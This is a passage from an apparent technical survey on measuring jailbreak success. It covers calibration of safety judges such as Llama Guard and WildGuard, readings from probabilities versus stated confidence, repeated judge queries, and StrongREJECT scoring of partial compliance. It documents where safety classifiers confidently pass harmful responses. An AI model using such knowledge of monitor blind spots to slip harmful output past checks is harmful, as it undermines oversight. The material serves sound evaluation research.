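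The next table summarises the effect on the nine judges' average ECE for responses.

| Method | Data used in the test | Judges that improved | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | – | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | XSTest, 450 labelled prompts | 8 of 9 | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | One blank input | 2 of 9 | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | The whole test set, without labels | 5 of 9 | 21.4% |

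Temperature scaling was the most reliable method, but it helped only a little. It even raised the ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. The labels used to fit the temperature came from a different dataset than the responses, which probably limited the gains. For example, the temperature fitted on XSTest raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on WildGuard's responses from 11.1% to 13.0%, while using 100 labelled examples from WildGuard's own training data lowered it to 8.6%. The same 100 examples also lowered the ECE of the two older Llama Guards by about three percentage points each.

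Hu got much larger gains by fitting one temperature per model on half of the 1,400 items and testing it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, for example from 16.9% to 3.7% for Gemma-2-9B. Both halves came from the same seven datasets, so these gains are close to the best case. The best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0, and five of the six were above 5, the highest value Liu and colleagues tried. Temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items.

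Contextual calibration mostly worsened the judges' calibration on responses. It lowered the defensive Aegis-Guard's average ECE from 26.1% to 19.0%, but it raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 33.3%. MD-Judge gives a blank response an 89% probability of being safe, and the method wrongly treats this as bias. It worked better on prompts, where it improved five of six judges, usually slightly.

Batch calibration is a poor fit for measuring an ASR because it pulls the scores towards an even split between harmful and harmless, whatever the true split is. On SafeRLHF, where half the responses are harmful, it lowered MD-Judge's ECE from 9.4% to 8.3%. On WildGuard's data, where 17% are harmful, it raised the ECE from 7.7% to 22.9%. The distortion would be worse for a well-defended target, which might produce only 1% harmful responses.

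An evaluator who can label about 100 responses from the target under test should therefore use those labels to fit a temperature. Without any labels, it is safer to leave the scores unadjusted and treat them as a ranking.

### Newer judges

Newer classifiers aren't clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* compared several of them, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian. The table shows the ECE on the paper's three response datasets and the NLL averaged over all seven of its datasets, four of which contain only prompts.

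| Judge | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest responses | NLL, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 6.0% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 11.2% | 27.1% | 3.4% | 1.69 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 4.3% | 12.7% | 2.5% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.4% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 does slightly worse than its predecessor on ECE and far worse on NLL. A wrong verdict at 0.9 confidence adds 2.3 to the NLL before averaging, and one at 0.9999 adds 9.2, but the two affect ECE almost equally. Llama Guard 4 therefore probably gives some wrong verdicts with near-certain confidence, and a higher threshold won't remove those. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average ranking in the comparison, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, but its average ECE over all seven datasets was 13.8%, against 9.5% for Llama Guard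 3.

Results for the same judge differ a great deal between studies. WildGuard's ECE on BeaverTails is 12.7% here and 23.2% in Liu and colleagues' study. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on the same dataset, *Safety Reconstructed* reports 10.5% and *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.1%. Differences in sampling, bins and settings could all contribute; for instance, the *Safety Reconstructed* result used Qwen3Guard's "strict" mode. A published ECE is therefore a weak guide to how well calibrated a judge will be in another pipeline.

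More than one study has found Llama Guard 3 badly calibrated on BeaverTails. Its ECE there was 32.3% in the oldest study and 26.6% in *Safety Reconstructed*. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be more robust to changes in wording. After that training, Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of 23% to 25%, compared with about 10% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B.

Calibration can get much worse when the format changes. Pham and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE below 10% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 39% to 49% on three datasets of agent activity and custom safety policies. Llama Guard 3's ECE on the same three datasets was 32% to 41%. The team also trained its own classifier, with a confidence cut-off meant to let it decide at least 80% of cases automatically. On the new datasets, the classifier decided only 34% to 42% of cases automatically without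 special calibration training, and 73% to 78% with it. An evaluator who moves from chat jailbreaks to attacks on agents should expect to redo the calibration.

A classifier that only outputs a label can be well calibrated on familiar data. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3% for a guard that judges images and text. Rescaling with a single temperature reduced the error to 1.5%.

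Calibration evidence for jailbreak work still has large gaps. The BeaverTails and SafeRLHF responses come from small Alpaca models answering ordinary requests, so the newer figures are weak evidence about attacks on current targets. No one appears to have measured the calibration of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier, on complete responses. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included it in a comparison, but the task was to predict from the first 5 to 20 tokens whether the finished response would be harmful. Pham and colleagues also tested two closed judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could not report their ECE because the APIs returned no log-probabilities.

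## One judge read in several ways: token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated queries

To measure the effect of using a probability, an evaluator can keep the judge model fixed and change only how its judgement is read. This is cleaner than comparing an open classifier with a closed prompted judge, because those two differ in many other ways. Most of the fixed-model experiments use quality ratings or fact-checking, but a few use safety labels, including labels for HarmBench responses.

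### The written rating and the average rating

When a judge gives a rating, the evaluator can use the one it writes, which under greedy decoding is the most probable one. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can also average over all the possible ratings:

average rating = Σ k × p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of the rating k. Suppose a judge rates the restaurant reviews from 1 to 5 and gives a 2 a probability of 0.10, a 3 0.50, a 4 0.35 and a 5 0.05. It writes "3", but the average is 3.35. For another response, it gives a 1 a probability of 0.05, a 2 0.35, a 3 0.50 and a 4 0.10. It writes "3" again, but the average is 2.65. A threshold of 3 on the average rating separates the two responses, and no threshold on the written rating can.

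*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings, the average and the most probable answer, for GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges had to pick the better of two responses, as labelled in two public datasets, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the human raters agreed). A tie earned half a point. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

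The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench when the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first.

| Judge | All pairs, written rating | All pairs, average rating | Safety pairs, written rating | Safety pairs, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
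| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from ties. GPT-4o wrote the same rating for both responses on 17% of pairs, and Llama did so on 35%. On those pairs, the average rating was higher for the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Since a tie counts as half a point, breaking the ties this well should add about 3.7 and 6.7 percentage points, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1. Written ratings still tied often on a scale from 1 to 99. GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%, and Llama's fell only to 24%.

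The gains on the safety pairs were less than half as large. A jailbreak judge also compares each response with a fixed threshold rather than with another response, so these figures don't show how many labels would change. But the reason for the gain still applies, because responses with the same written rating always fall on the same side of the threshold.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for average ratings. They prove that two rating distributions can have the same most probable rating but different averages, as in the restaurant example. The reverse can also happen, since a judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both have an average of 3.

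They also measured how often a judge's ratings contradict its direct comparison of the same two responses. For Llama-3.1-70B, the contradiction rate fell from 23.3% of pairs with written ratings to 14.9% with average ratings on a finer scale. This drop probably overstates the benefit, because two equal ratings count as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison picks a winner. Even breaking ties at random could lower the rate.

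*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreaks by having a model rate how malicious a user's prompt is from 0 to 9 and, in a second call, how benign it is. The final score is the mean of the first rating and 9 minus the second, which is meant to reduce bias from either question. SelfGrader rates prompts before the target model responds, so its results don't show how well the method would judge responses.

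### Reasoning makes scores more extreme

Xu's fact-checking judge gave its verdict a probability of almost exactly 1 after it had written its reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a milder effect. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before rating a RewardBench response, the standard deviation of its rating distribution fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the 9-point scale. For judges that rated responses, the average rating was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. The small models, however, needed to reason when they had to name the better response directly. The study tried only one explanation prompt per format, so a better prompt might change the result.

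The best evidence on safety labels comes from Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning, then read the model's judgement in two ways. In one, a script filled in the model's answer up to the label and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" there. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning first, and the script then read the same two probabilities.

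The test covered nine datasets, four of user prompts and five of responses. The accuracy figures in the table use a threshold of 0.5. The recall figures use the threshold that finds as many harmful items as possible while flagging at most 1% or 5% of the harmless ones.

| Measure | All nine datasets, no reasoning | All nine datasets, reasoning | HarmBench responses, no reasoning | HarmBench responses, reasoning |
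|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% | 83.4% | 70.9% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.710 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 40.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 62.6% | 46.0% | 52.7% | 0.4% |

A limit of 1% sounds strict, but on a well-defended target even a 5% false-positive rate can produce more false successes than real ones.

Reasoning raised average accuracy, but the gain was less consistent on responses, which are what a jailbreak judge has to classify. Accuracy rose on all four prompt datasets but on only two of the five response datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning judge flagged 44% of the harmless HarmBench responses.

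The recall of 0.0% on HarmBench depends on very few responses. The set has about 330 harmless responses, so a 1% limit on false positives allows only three, and four harmless responses with very high scores can reduce recall to zero. But a 5% limit allows 16, and recall was still only 0.4%. Either many harmless responses outscored nearly all the harmful ones, or many responses of both kinds had scores so close to 1 that they were rounded to the same value. In the second case, log-odds at full precision might recover some of the ranking.

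To see where the extreme scores came from, Chegini and colleagues cut the judge's reasoning off after each token and read the probability of "Unsafe". For one safe prompt, the probability began at 9% and ended at 99%. Averaged over all the false positives, it rose steadily towards certainty. Some rise is expected because this average includes only safe cases that the judge ended up flagging. But those cases only had to finish above 50%, and they finished close to 100%. The false positives therefore score as high as the correct "Unsafe" verdicts, so raising the threshold removes both.

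All eight models they tested without fine-tuning also had higher average recall at 1% false positives without reasoning than with it. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, average recall was 31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% with it, although its accuracy was almost the same. On HarmBench, its recall was 24.9% without reasoning and 1.5% with it. But Qwen2.5-14B had higher recall on HarmBench with reasoning (28.9%) than without it (13.2%). Evaluators should expect reasoning to lower recall at this false positive rate by default, but they should still check their own judge.

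Chegini and colleagues suggest averaging the scores a judge gives with and without reasoning. This worked well for detecting answers that a source text doesn't support. On one such dataset, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged score.

The combined score helped less on safety. For the five standard models, its average recall was higher than either mode's alone in three cases, by at most 1.3 percentage points. In the other two, it was 1.7 and 3.1 points lower than when the judge answered directly, without reasoning. An evaluator who can read probabilities and wants few false successes should therefore start with the direct answer, which also takes less compute.

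### Asking the judge how sure it is

An evaluator who can see only the judge's text output can ask it to state its confidence as a number. For example, the judge prompt in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) calls for a rating of 0 or 1, a short rationale and then a confidence between 0 and 100%.

This number describes the verdict the judge chose, so the evaluator has to convert it before setting a threshold:

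harm score from stated confidence = c if the verdict is "yes", and 1 − c if it is "no"

A "no" with 95% confidence becomes 0.05, and a "yes" with 55% confidence becomes 0.55. Sun and colleagues argue that stated confidence is underrated partly because researchers often skip this conversion.

After the conversion, stated confidence ranked cases well in their tests on reading comprehension, logical inference and biomedical questions. They excluded two of the 27 combinations of model and dataset because the output was often unreadable. Over the remaining 25, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.95, on a scale where random ordering scores 0 and perfect ordering scores 1.

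Only two of the nine models exposed log-probabilities, and for those two, token probabilities ranked cases only slightly better than stated confidence did. The main weakness of stated confidence was that it took so few distinct values. GPT-5 nano gave nearly the same confidence every time, which left no choice of threshold.

Chegini and colleagues found the same weakness with safety labels. They asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared thresholds on the stated confidence with thresholds on the label's probability. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate.

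| Dataset | Token probability, no reasoning | Token probability, reasoning | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench responses | 10.6% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails responses | 20.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SafeRLHF responses | 7.4% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard responses | 21.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| XSTest responses | 94.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
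| All nine datasets | 30.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Despite the zeros, the two scores put the HarmBench responses in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 without reasoning and 0.84 with it. Chegini and colleagues attribute the zeros to the small number of distinct values. Suppose a judge answers "unsafe, 100" for 60% of harmful responses and 4% of harmless ones. Even the highest possible threshold flags 4% of the harmless responses, so no threshold meets the 1% limit, and recall at that limit is 0. The evaluator can still use the threshold that gives 60% recall and a 4% false positive rate, but can't choose a stricter one.

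The prompt may have made the results worse. Its example verdicts on responses pair "Safe" with a confidence of 92 and "Unsafe" with 35, so a model could easily mistake the number for a safety rating. The wording also affected the token probabilities. Without reasoning, the same model's recall on HarmBench was 10.6% under this prompt and 24.9% under the study's ordinary prompt, which didn't ask for a confidence.

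Reasoning improved stated confidence on average and made token probabilities worse. With reasoning on, the average gap between the two was only 1.3 percentage points, although token probabilities still did better on all five response datasets. An evaluator who can't see the log-probabilities of a closed model that always reasons, such as GPT-6 Astra, may therefore lose less than the results for direct answers suggest.

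Models newer than QwQ-32B might state their confidence better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that the evidence for preferring log-probabilities mostly predates 2025. It tests whether a better prompt can make stated confidence as informative as log-probabilities in 18 GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and recommends wider use of graded scores. But its judges score general output quality, so a jailbreak evaluator would still need to test the prompt on safety labels.

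*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared a judge's confidence with human rechecks of about 80 jailbreak responses from each of 12 target models. Across the models, the correlation between the judge's average confidence and its agreement with people was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the judge's confidence "gives no warning" of its errors.

Twelve data points can't support such a strong conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.75. The test also compares averages across target models. A judge could have the same average confidence on two models and still have lower confidence on the particular responses it gets wrong, and a useful threshold depends on that difference.

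### Asking the judge several times

Another substitute for a probability is to query the judge repeatedly and use the share of "yes" answers to estimate the harm score, with the sampling error described earlier. The closest test on jailbreaks is in *The Great Pretender*, which used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges and counted a success only if all ten judge calls returned "harmful".

At a judge temperature of 0, calling the judge ten times instead of once did not change the attack success rate in any of the 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. At a temperature of 1, the rate was between 15 and 54 percentage points lower than at 0. The largest drop was from 86% to 32%, for the multi-turn attack Crescendo.

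The paper treats this as evidence that published success rates are inflated, but the rule explains much of the drop. If the judge flags a response with probability s, ten independent calls all flag it with probability s^10, which is only 35% for s = 0.9 and 11% for s = 0.8. Requiring ten out of ten therefore acts as a soft threshold near 0.93, while a temperature of 0 gives a threshold of 0.5. The test set also had only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Because Llama Guard's probabilities are readable, a single call would have shown which responses were borderline.

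Repeating a judge's scoring can also make it look more stable than it is. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) ran its safety judge three times on identical outputs and found almost no change in the average scores for most models. Averages can stay stable even when the labels for individual responses change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Ten yes/no verdicts can produce only 11 different shares of "yes", from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. That is no finer than the confidence many models state in a single call. An evaluator making ten calls should therefore ask for a number each time, and perhaps vary the question.

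Sun and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0 and sent ten different queries for each case. In one version, the queries were paraphrases of the task. In the other, they were hand-written sub-questions, such as whether a passage explicitly supports an answer. A logistic regression trained on labelled cases then combined the ten resulting numbers into one score.

| Method | Calls per case | Distinct confidence levels | Ranked better than stated confidence |
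|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | Median 6, range 1–13 | – |
| Ten sub-questions with trained weights | 10 | Median 228, range 1–282 | 4 of 25 |
| Ten paraphrases with trained weights | 10 | Not reported | 9 of 25 |

The sub-questions gave enough thresholds in 22 of the 25 combinations. The other three used GPT-5 nano, which still gave only one level. But the ranking often got worse. It improved mostly where the model had been less than about 85% accurate. For example, paraphrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.80 to 0.95 on the inference task. Above about 90% accuracy, the area fell by an average of 0.048. The worst case was GPT-4.1 mini on biomedical questions, where the sub-questions lowered the area from 0.95 to 0.67, although the paraphrases gave 0.96.

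Averaging the ten answers is riskier than training the weights. On the inference task, the average ranked cases worse than random ordering would, because a high answer to some sub-questions pointed towards "yes" and a high answer to others towards "no". An evaluator without labels should at least make sure that a higher number means more harm on every question.

The shortage of thresholds also occurs with safety labels, as the zeros for QwQ-32B show. But the ranking results may not hold when harmful responses are rare. Between 62% and 66% of the cases in these datasets were positive, whereas an attack on a well-defended model may produce 1% or 2% harmful responses. The evaluator then needs a threshold that very few harmless responses pass, and these datasets provide little evidence about performance at such thresholds.

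In Mu's test on jailbreaks, JADES, which uses sub-questions, clearly beat a single yes/no question to the same model. This makes sub-questions more promising for jailbreak judges than the fact-checking results suggest, though Mu compared labels, not the ranking of scores.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), the closest safety study on paraphrases, reworded or translated about 350 safety prompts to see whether six judges changed their evaluations. It used no reference labels, so it can't show whether averaging over different wordings brings a judge closer to human opinion.

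Access to token probabilities can make repeated calls unnecessary. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) asks a model for a confidence number and uses the probabilities of its two digits to compute an average over all the numbers the model might have written. With Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets, this average identified doubtful cases about as well as sampling the stated confidence several times (scores of 0.736 and 0.734). The sampling cost 6.8 times as much as asking for the label alone.

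### One safety judge with and without its probability

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two readings on safety labels by using each as a reward to train chat models to respond more safely. Jev is a closed commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. For each response to a harmful prompt, one reward was 1 minus Jev's harm score. The other was 1 if the harm score was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

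Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, also labelled the responses during training, and the team counted those it labelled unsafe but Jev rated safe with at least 93% confidence. These responses became rarer in all 11 training runs that used the probability as the reward, and statistically significantly so in seven. They became significantly more common in both runs that used the yes/no reward.

One likely reason is that a yes/no reward treats a harm score of 0.49 the same as one of 0.01, so the chat model gains nothing by becoming safer once its score is below the threshold. The evidence comes from only two runs on one model, depends on Qwen3Guard's labels, and concerns training rather than measurement. But it is a rare case where researchers kept a safety judge fixed, discarded only its probability, and got a worse outcome.

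The same study shows that a well-calibrated judge can still miss harmful responses with high confidence. On responses from WildGuard's test set, Jev's expected calibration error was 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6% for WildGuard. But Jev passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11%) with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence, so all of its errors at that level were missed harm. These errors are compatible with good calibration, because a calibrated judge can be wrong a few percent of the time at that level.

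The team's system sends any verdict with less than 93% confidence to a stronger judge, and 19% of verdicts fell below that threshold. Raising the threshold to 99% cut the share of harmful responses that the first judge confidently labelled harmless to 1.9%, but it also meant that 63% of all responses were sent to the stronger judge.

A second judge may not catch the confident misses. Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 of the 30 responses, compared with about 3 expected if the two judges' errors were independent. The team also had people label responses from late in training and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. None of the language models they tried as judges, including frontier models, caught more than one of the ten.

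### Options for a text-only judge

When a judge returns only text, several measures can substitute for a harm score. Two of them, the judge's stated confidence and signs of doubt in its written reasoning, need only the original call. *VERDI* (2026) looks for such signs of doubt in judges that check claims against evidence, using three features of the written analysis. *VERDI*'s confidence score had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 on GPT-5.4 mini's factual judgements.

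Changing the prompt can also raise recall at no extra cost. Chegini and colleagues told judges to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. For QwQ-32B with reasoning, the instruction raised recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% on a dataset of user prompts. They measured recall using token probabilities, so it isn't clear how much the written verdicts would improve.

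| Option | Calls for 1,000 responses | What the evaluator gets | Closest evidence on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with stated confidence | 1,000 | A few thresholds | QwQ-32B had no usable threshold at 1% false positives on HarmBench |
| Confidence from the written reasoning | 1,000 | A graded score | None; tested on fact-checking |
| Ten repeated verdicts | 10,000 | 11 levels | Tested with Llama Guard on ten prompts |
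| Ten paraphrases with trained weights | 10,000, plus labels | Probably many levels | None |
| Ten sub-questions with trained weights | 10,000, plus labels | Usually over 100 levels | JADES did well, but with its own questions and weights |

It is probably best to start by having the judge reason, give a verdict and then state its confidence. The evaluator converts the confidence to a harm score and, on a human-labelled sample, calculates the true- and false-positive rates with each distinct score as the threshold. Each pair of rates is an available operating point. If one is good enough, the evaluator does not need more calls.

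If none is, the evaluator can repeat the query only for doubtful responses. If a fifth of 1,000 responses are doubtful and each gets nine more calls, the total is 2,800 calls, compared with 10,000 if every response were judged ten times. This won't catch errors the judge made confidently, so people need to read a random sample of the responses it confidently passed.

No published test seems to compare token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated queries for a current closed model on the same human-labelled jailbreak responses. Such a test would be cheap to run on a closed model that returns log-probabilities, such as Gemini on Vertex AI. For each of the roughly 600 HarmBench responses, one call would provide both the token probabilities and the stated confidence, and ten more would provide the repeated verdicts, for a total of about 6,600 calls.

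## Scoring partial compliance

A harm score of 0.5 means the judge assigns equal probability to the response being a success or a failure, while a compliance grade of 0.5 means the response gives about half the help the attacker wanted. Both run from 0 to 1, so they are easy to confuse, and two sets of very different responses can have the same average.

Suppose one evaluator has ten harm scores from a calibrated judge, another has ten compliance grades from an accurate grader, and all twenty numbers are 0.5.

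| | Ten harm scores of 0.5 | Ten compliance grades of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the attacker probably has | Five successes and five failures | Ten half-answers |
| What a careful human check would do | Move each score to 0 or 1 | Leave the grades near 0.5 |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | About 50% | 0% or 100%, depending on the cut-off |

The harm score of a partial answer depends on how the judge's prompt defines success. HarmBench counts any clear attempt as a success, so a judge that applies this criterion well should give the three bland restaurant reviews a harm score near 1. If the prompt required all ten reviews, the score should be near 0. A score in the middle is most likely when the prompt doesn't specify how to treat partial answers. A clearer prompt therefore pushes the score toward 0 or 1, which makes it a worse measure of how much the response helps.

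The software package that Souly and colleagues released with their benchmark, StrongREJECT, seems in one place to treat a judge's confidence as a measure of dangerousness. It provides "dangerousness weights", computed by Llama Guard, for a set of dangerous biology and chemistry questions. The variable is called pr_unsafe, so each weight is presumably the probability that Llama Guard gives to "unsafe". That probability measures confidence, so a question about a mild irritant could get the same 0.99 as one about a nerve agent.

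### How StrongREJECT grades a response

One reason jailbreaks produce many partial answers is that they make the target model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested for this loss of capability by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful questions even without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak can only change the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary chat models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on 171 harmless exam questions.

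The StrongREJECT score is meant to capture this loss of quality. In the text version, a general-purpose model applies the rubric introduced earlier. Most of the paper's tests use GPT-4o mini. If the target model doesn't refuse, the score depends only on how specific and convincing the response is. For example, a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness give a score of 0.625.

Souly and colleagues chose the two qualities through a small experiment. They had a judge rate responses to 15 prompts on ten features, such as "articulate" and "comprehensive", and used a regression to find which features best predicted their own scores. They kept the two most consistent predictors and weighted them equally, because the best-fitting weights changed a lot with the mix of prompts and responses.

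Some of the rubric's instructions affect how partial answers are scored. A judge undecided between two ratings must give the higher one. Disclaimers don't lower the score unless they appear inside content the user wanted to use, such as a fake news article. The "refused" item covers refusals and also any response with no specific, helpful information, even if it is friendly and long.

None of this requires access to probabilities. The implementation in UK Government BEIS's *StrongREJECT* extracts the three numbers from the judge's text with a pattern search. According to the documentation for StrongREJECT's *strong_reject.evaluate*, evaluators can list several judge models, and the package tries the next one if a judge returns an invalid answer. This avoids missing scores, but a single set of results can contain grades from different judges, so the evaluator should record which model graded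 each response.

The second version is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Souly and colleagues trained it on about 15,000 responses that GPT-4 Turbo had graded using the rubric, with scores rounded to five levels. The small model therefore learned to predict GPT-4 Turbo's grades rather than human grades. It writes its rating as a single token from 1 to 5, and the package returns a score between 0 and 1.

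Neither the paper nor the documentation gives the formula for turning the rating token into that score. The natural choice is the average rating from the previous section, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 5, 0.2 to 4, 0.1 to 3 and 0.1 to 1, the average gives a score of 0.80, while the most probable rating alone would give 1.0. Evaluators can find out which method they are using from the code of their installed version.

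### The two versions against human ratings

Souly and colleagues tested the judges on their 1,361 human-rated responses. The raters had to imagine they were malicious users and rate how much each response would help them, from 1 (useless) to 5 (as much help as a competent model could give). The researchers rescaled the median ratings to run from 0 to 1.

In the table, bias is the average difference between the judge's score and the human score, and error is the average absolute difference. The rank correlation measures how closely each judge's ranking of 17 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the human ranking.

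| Judge | Bias | Error, all responses | Error, responses people rated above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |

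On responses that gave at least some help, the text rubric was closer to the human ratings than the fine-tuned version was. The fine-tuned version was slightly better at ranking attacks in all four groupings of the target models, but some of those groups overlap, and with 17 attacks the difference between 0.846 and 0.900 could easily be due to chance.

The published figures also reveal how many responses gave any help. Responses that people rated 0 got an average of 0.039 from the rubric, and that average is also the rubric's error on them. If f is the share of such responses, then

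0.077 = 0.039 × f + 0.196 × (1 − f)

which gives f ≈ 0.76. The fine-tuned version's figures give almost the same answer. So about three quarters of the responses were useless to an attacker, and the comparison on helpful responses rests on roughly 330 of them. Those 330 include complete answers as well as partial ones, so this isn't a pure test of partial compliance.

By the same arithmetic, the rubric's scores on the helpful responses were about 0.07 too low on average, and the fine-tuned version's were about 0.21 too low. The fine-tuned version's average error on these responses was 0.244, so nearly all of its error came from scoring too low. If its score is an average rating, some of this bias is expected, because any doubt about a perfect answer can only lower the score. The documentation also gives a default maximum response length of 512, presumably in tokens, so the useful end of a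 long answer may be cut off before the judge scores it.

An evaluator can correct much of a one-sided error by using some human-graded responses to fit a rising curve that maps the fine-tuned judge's scores to human grades. Nobody seems to have published this, so we don't know whether the corrected scores would be better than the rubric's.

The results are good evidence that a judge doesn't need probabilities to grade partial compliance well. A closed model that returned only text did at least as well, because it used a rubric for rating how much help the response gave. But the test can't isolate the effect of using probabilities, because the two versions also differ in size, in training and in whether they reason first.

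The HarmBench classifier adds to the doubt because it was built to give a yes/no label, yet its error on helpful responses was about the same as the fine-tuned version's. This would make sense if many of the helpful responses were complete answers. But the package's documentation lists the classifier's output as a number between 0 and 1, so Souly and colleagues may have used its probability instead of its label.

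### The two versions on newer models

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used both versions to study what happens when attackers modify open models, mainly by fine-tuning them. They tested 21 models and graded the answers with GPT-4o mini, using the rubric, and with the fine-tuned Gemma model. The table gives the average score over the malicious attacks for six of the models.

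| Model | Rubric | Fine-tuned version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The fine-tuned version scores every model 0.09 to 0.15 lower than the rubric does. The human comparison implies a similar gap of about 0.14 on helpful responses, so the two judges seem to differ consistently. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore probably stricter with the fine-tuned version.

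The two versions agree on the main patterns. Both give Qwen3's chat models lower scores than its base models, which have had no chat training, and both show the opposite for Llama 3. They disagree on small differences. CRL is a defence meant to stop a model from giving detailed answers to harmful requests. Under malicious attacks, the rubric shows no difference with CRL, while the fine-tuned version shows a drop of 0.06. A paper about CRL could report a small benefit or none, depending on which version it used.

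These are averages, and Hossain and colleagues don't report how often the two versions agree on individual responses. They also chose the attack settings that produced the highest scores, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same responses.

The text version has another advantage here, because its separate ratings can explain a score. After tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, which might suggest that the small model's safety training was harder to remove. But the two refused almost equally often (12% and 10%), and the small model simply wrote worse answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average refusal rate of 10%, a specificity of 4.82 and a convincingness of 4.75. Putting these into the rubric's formula gives

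0.90 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8 ≈ 0.85

so its score of 0.85 comes from a few refusals and many nearly complete answers. It would be wrong to read it as a model that gives 85% of the help each time.

### Top marks and middle labels

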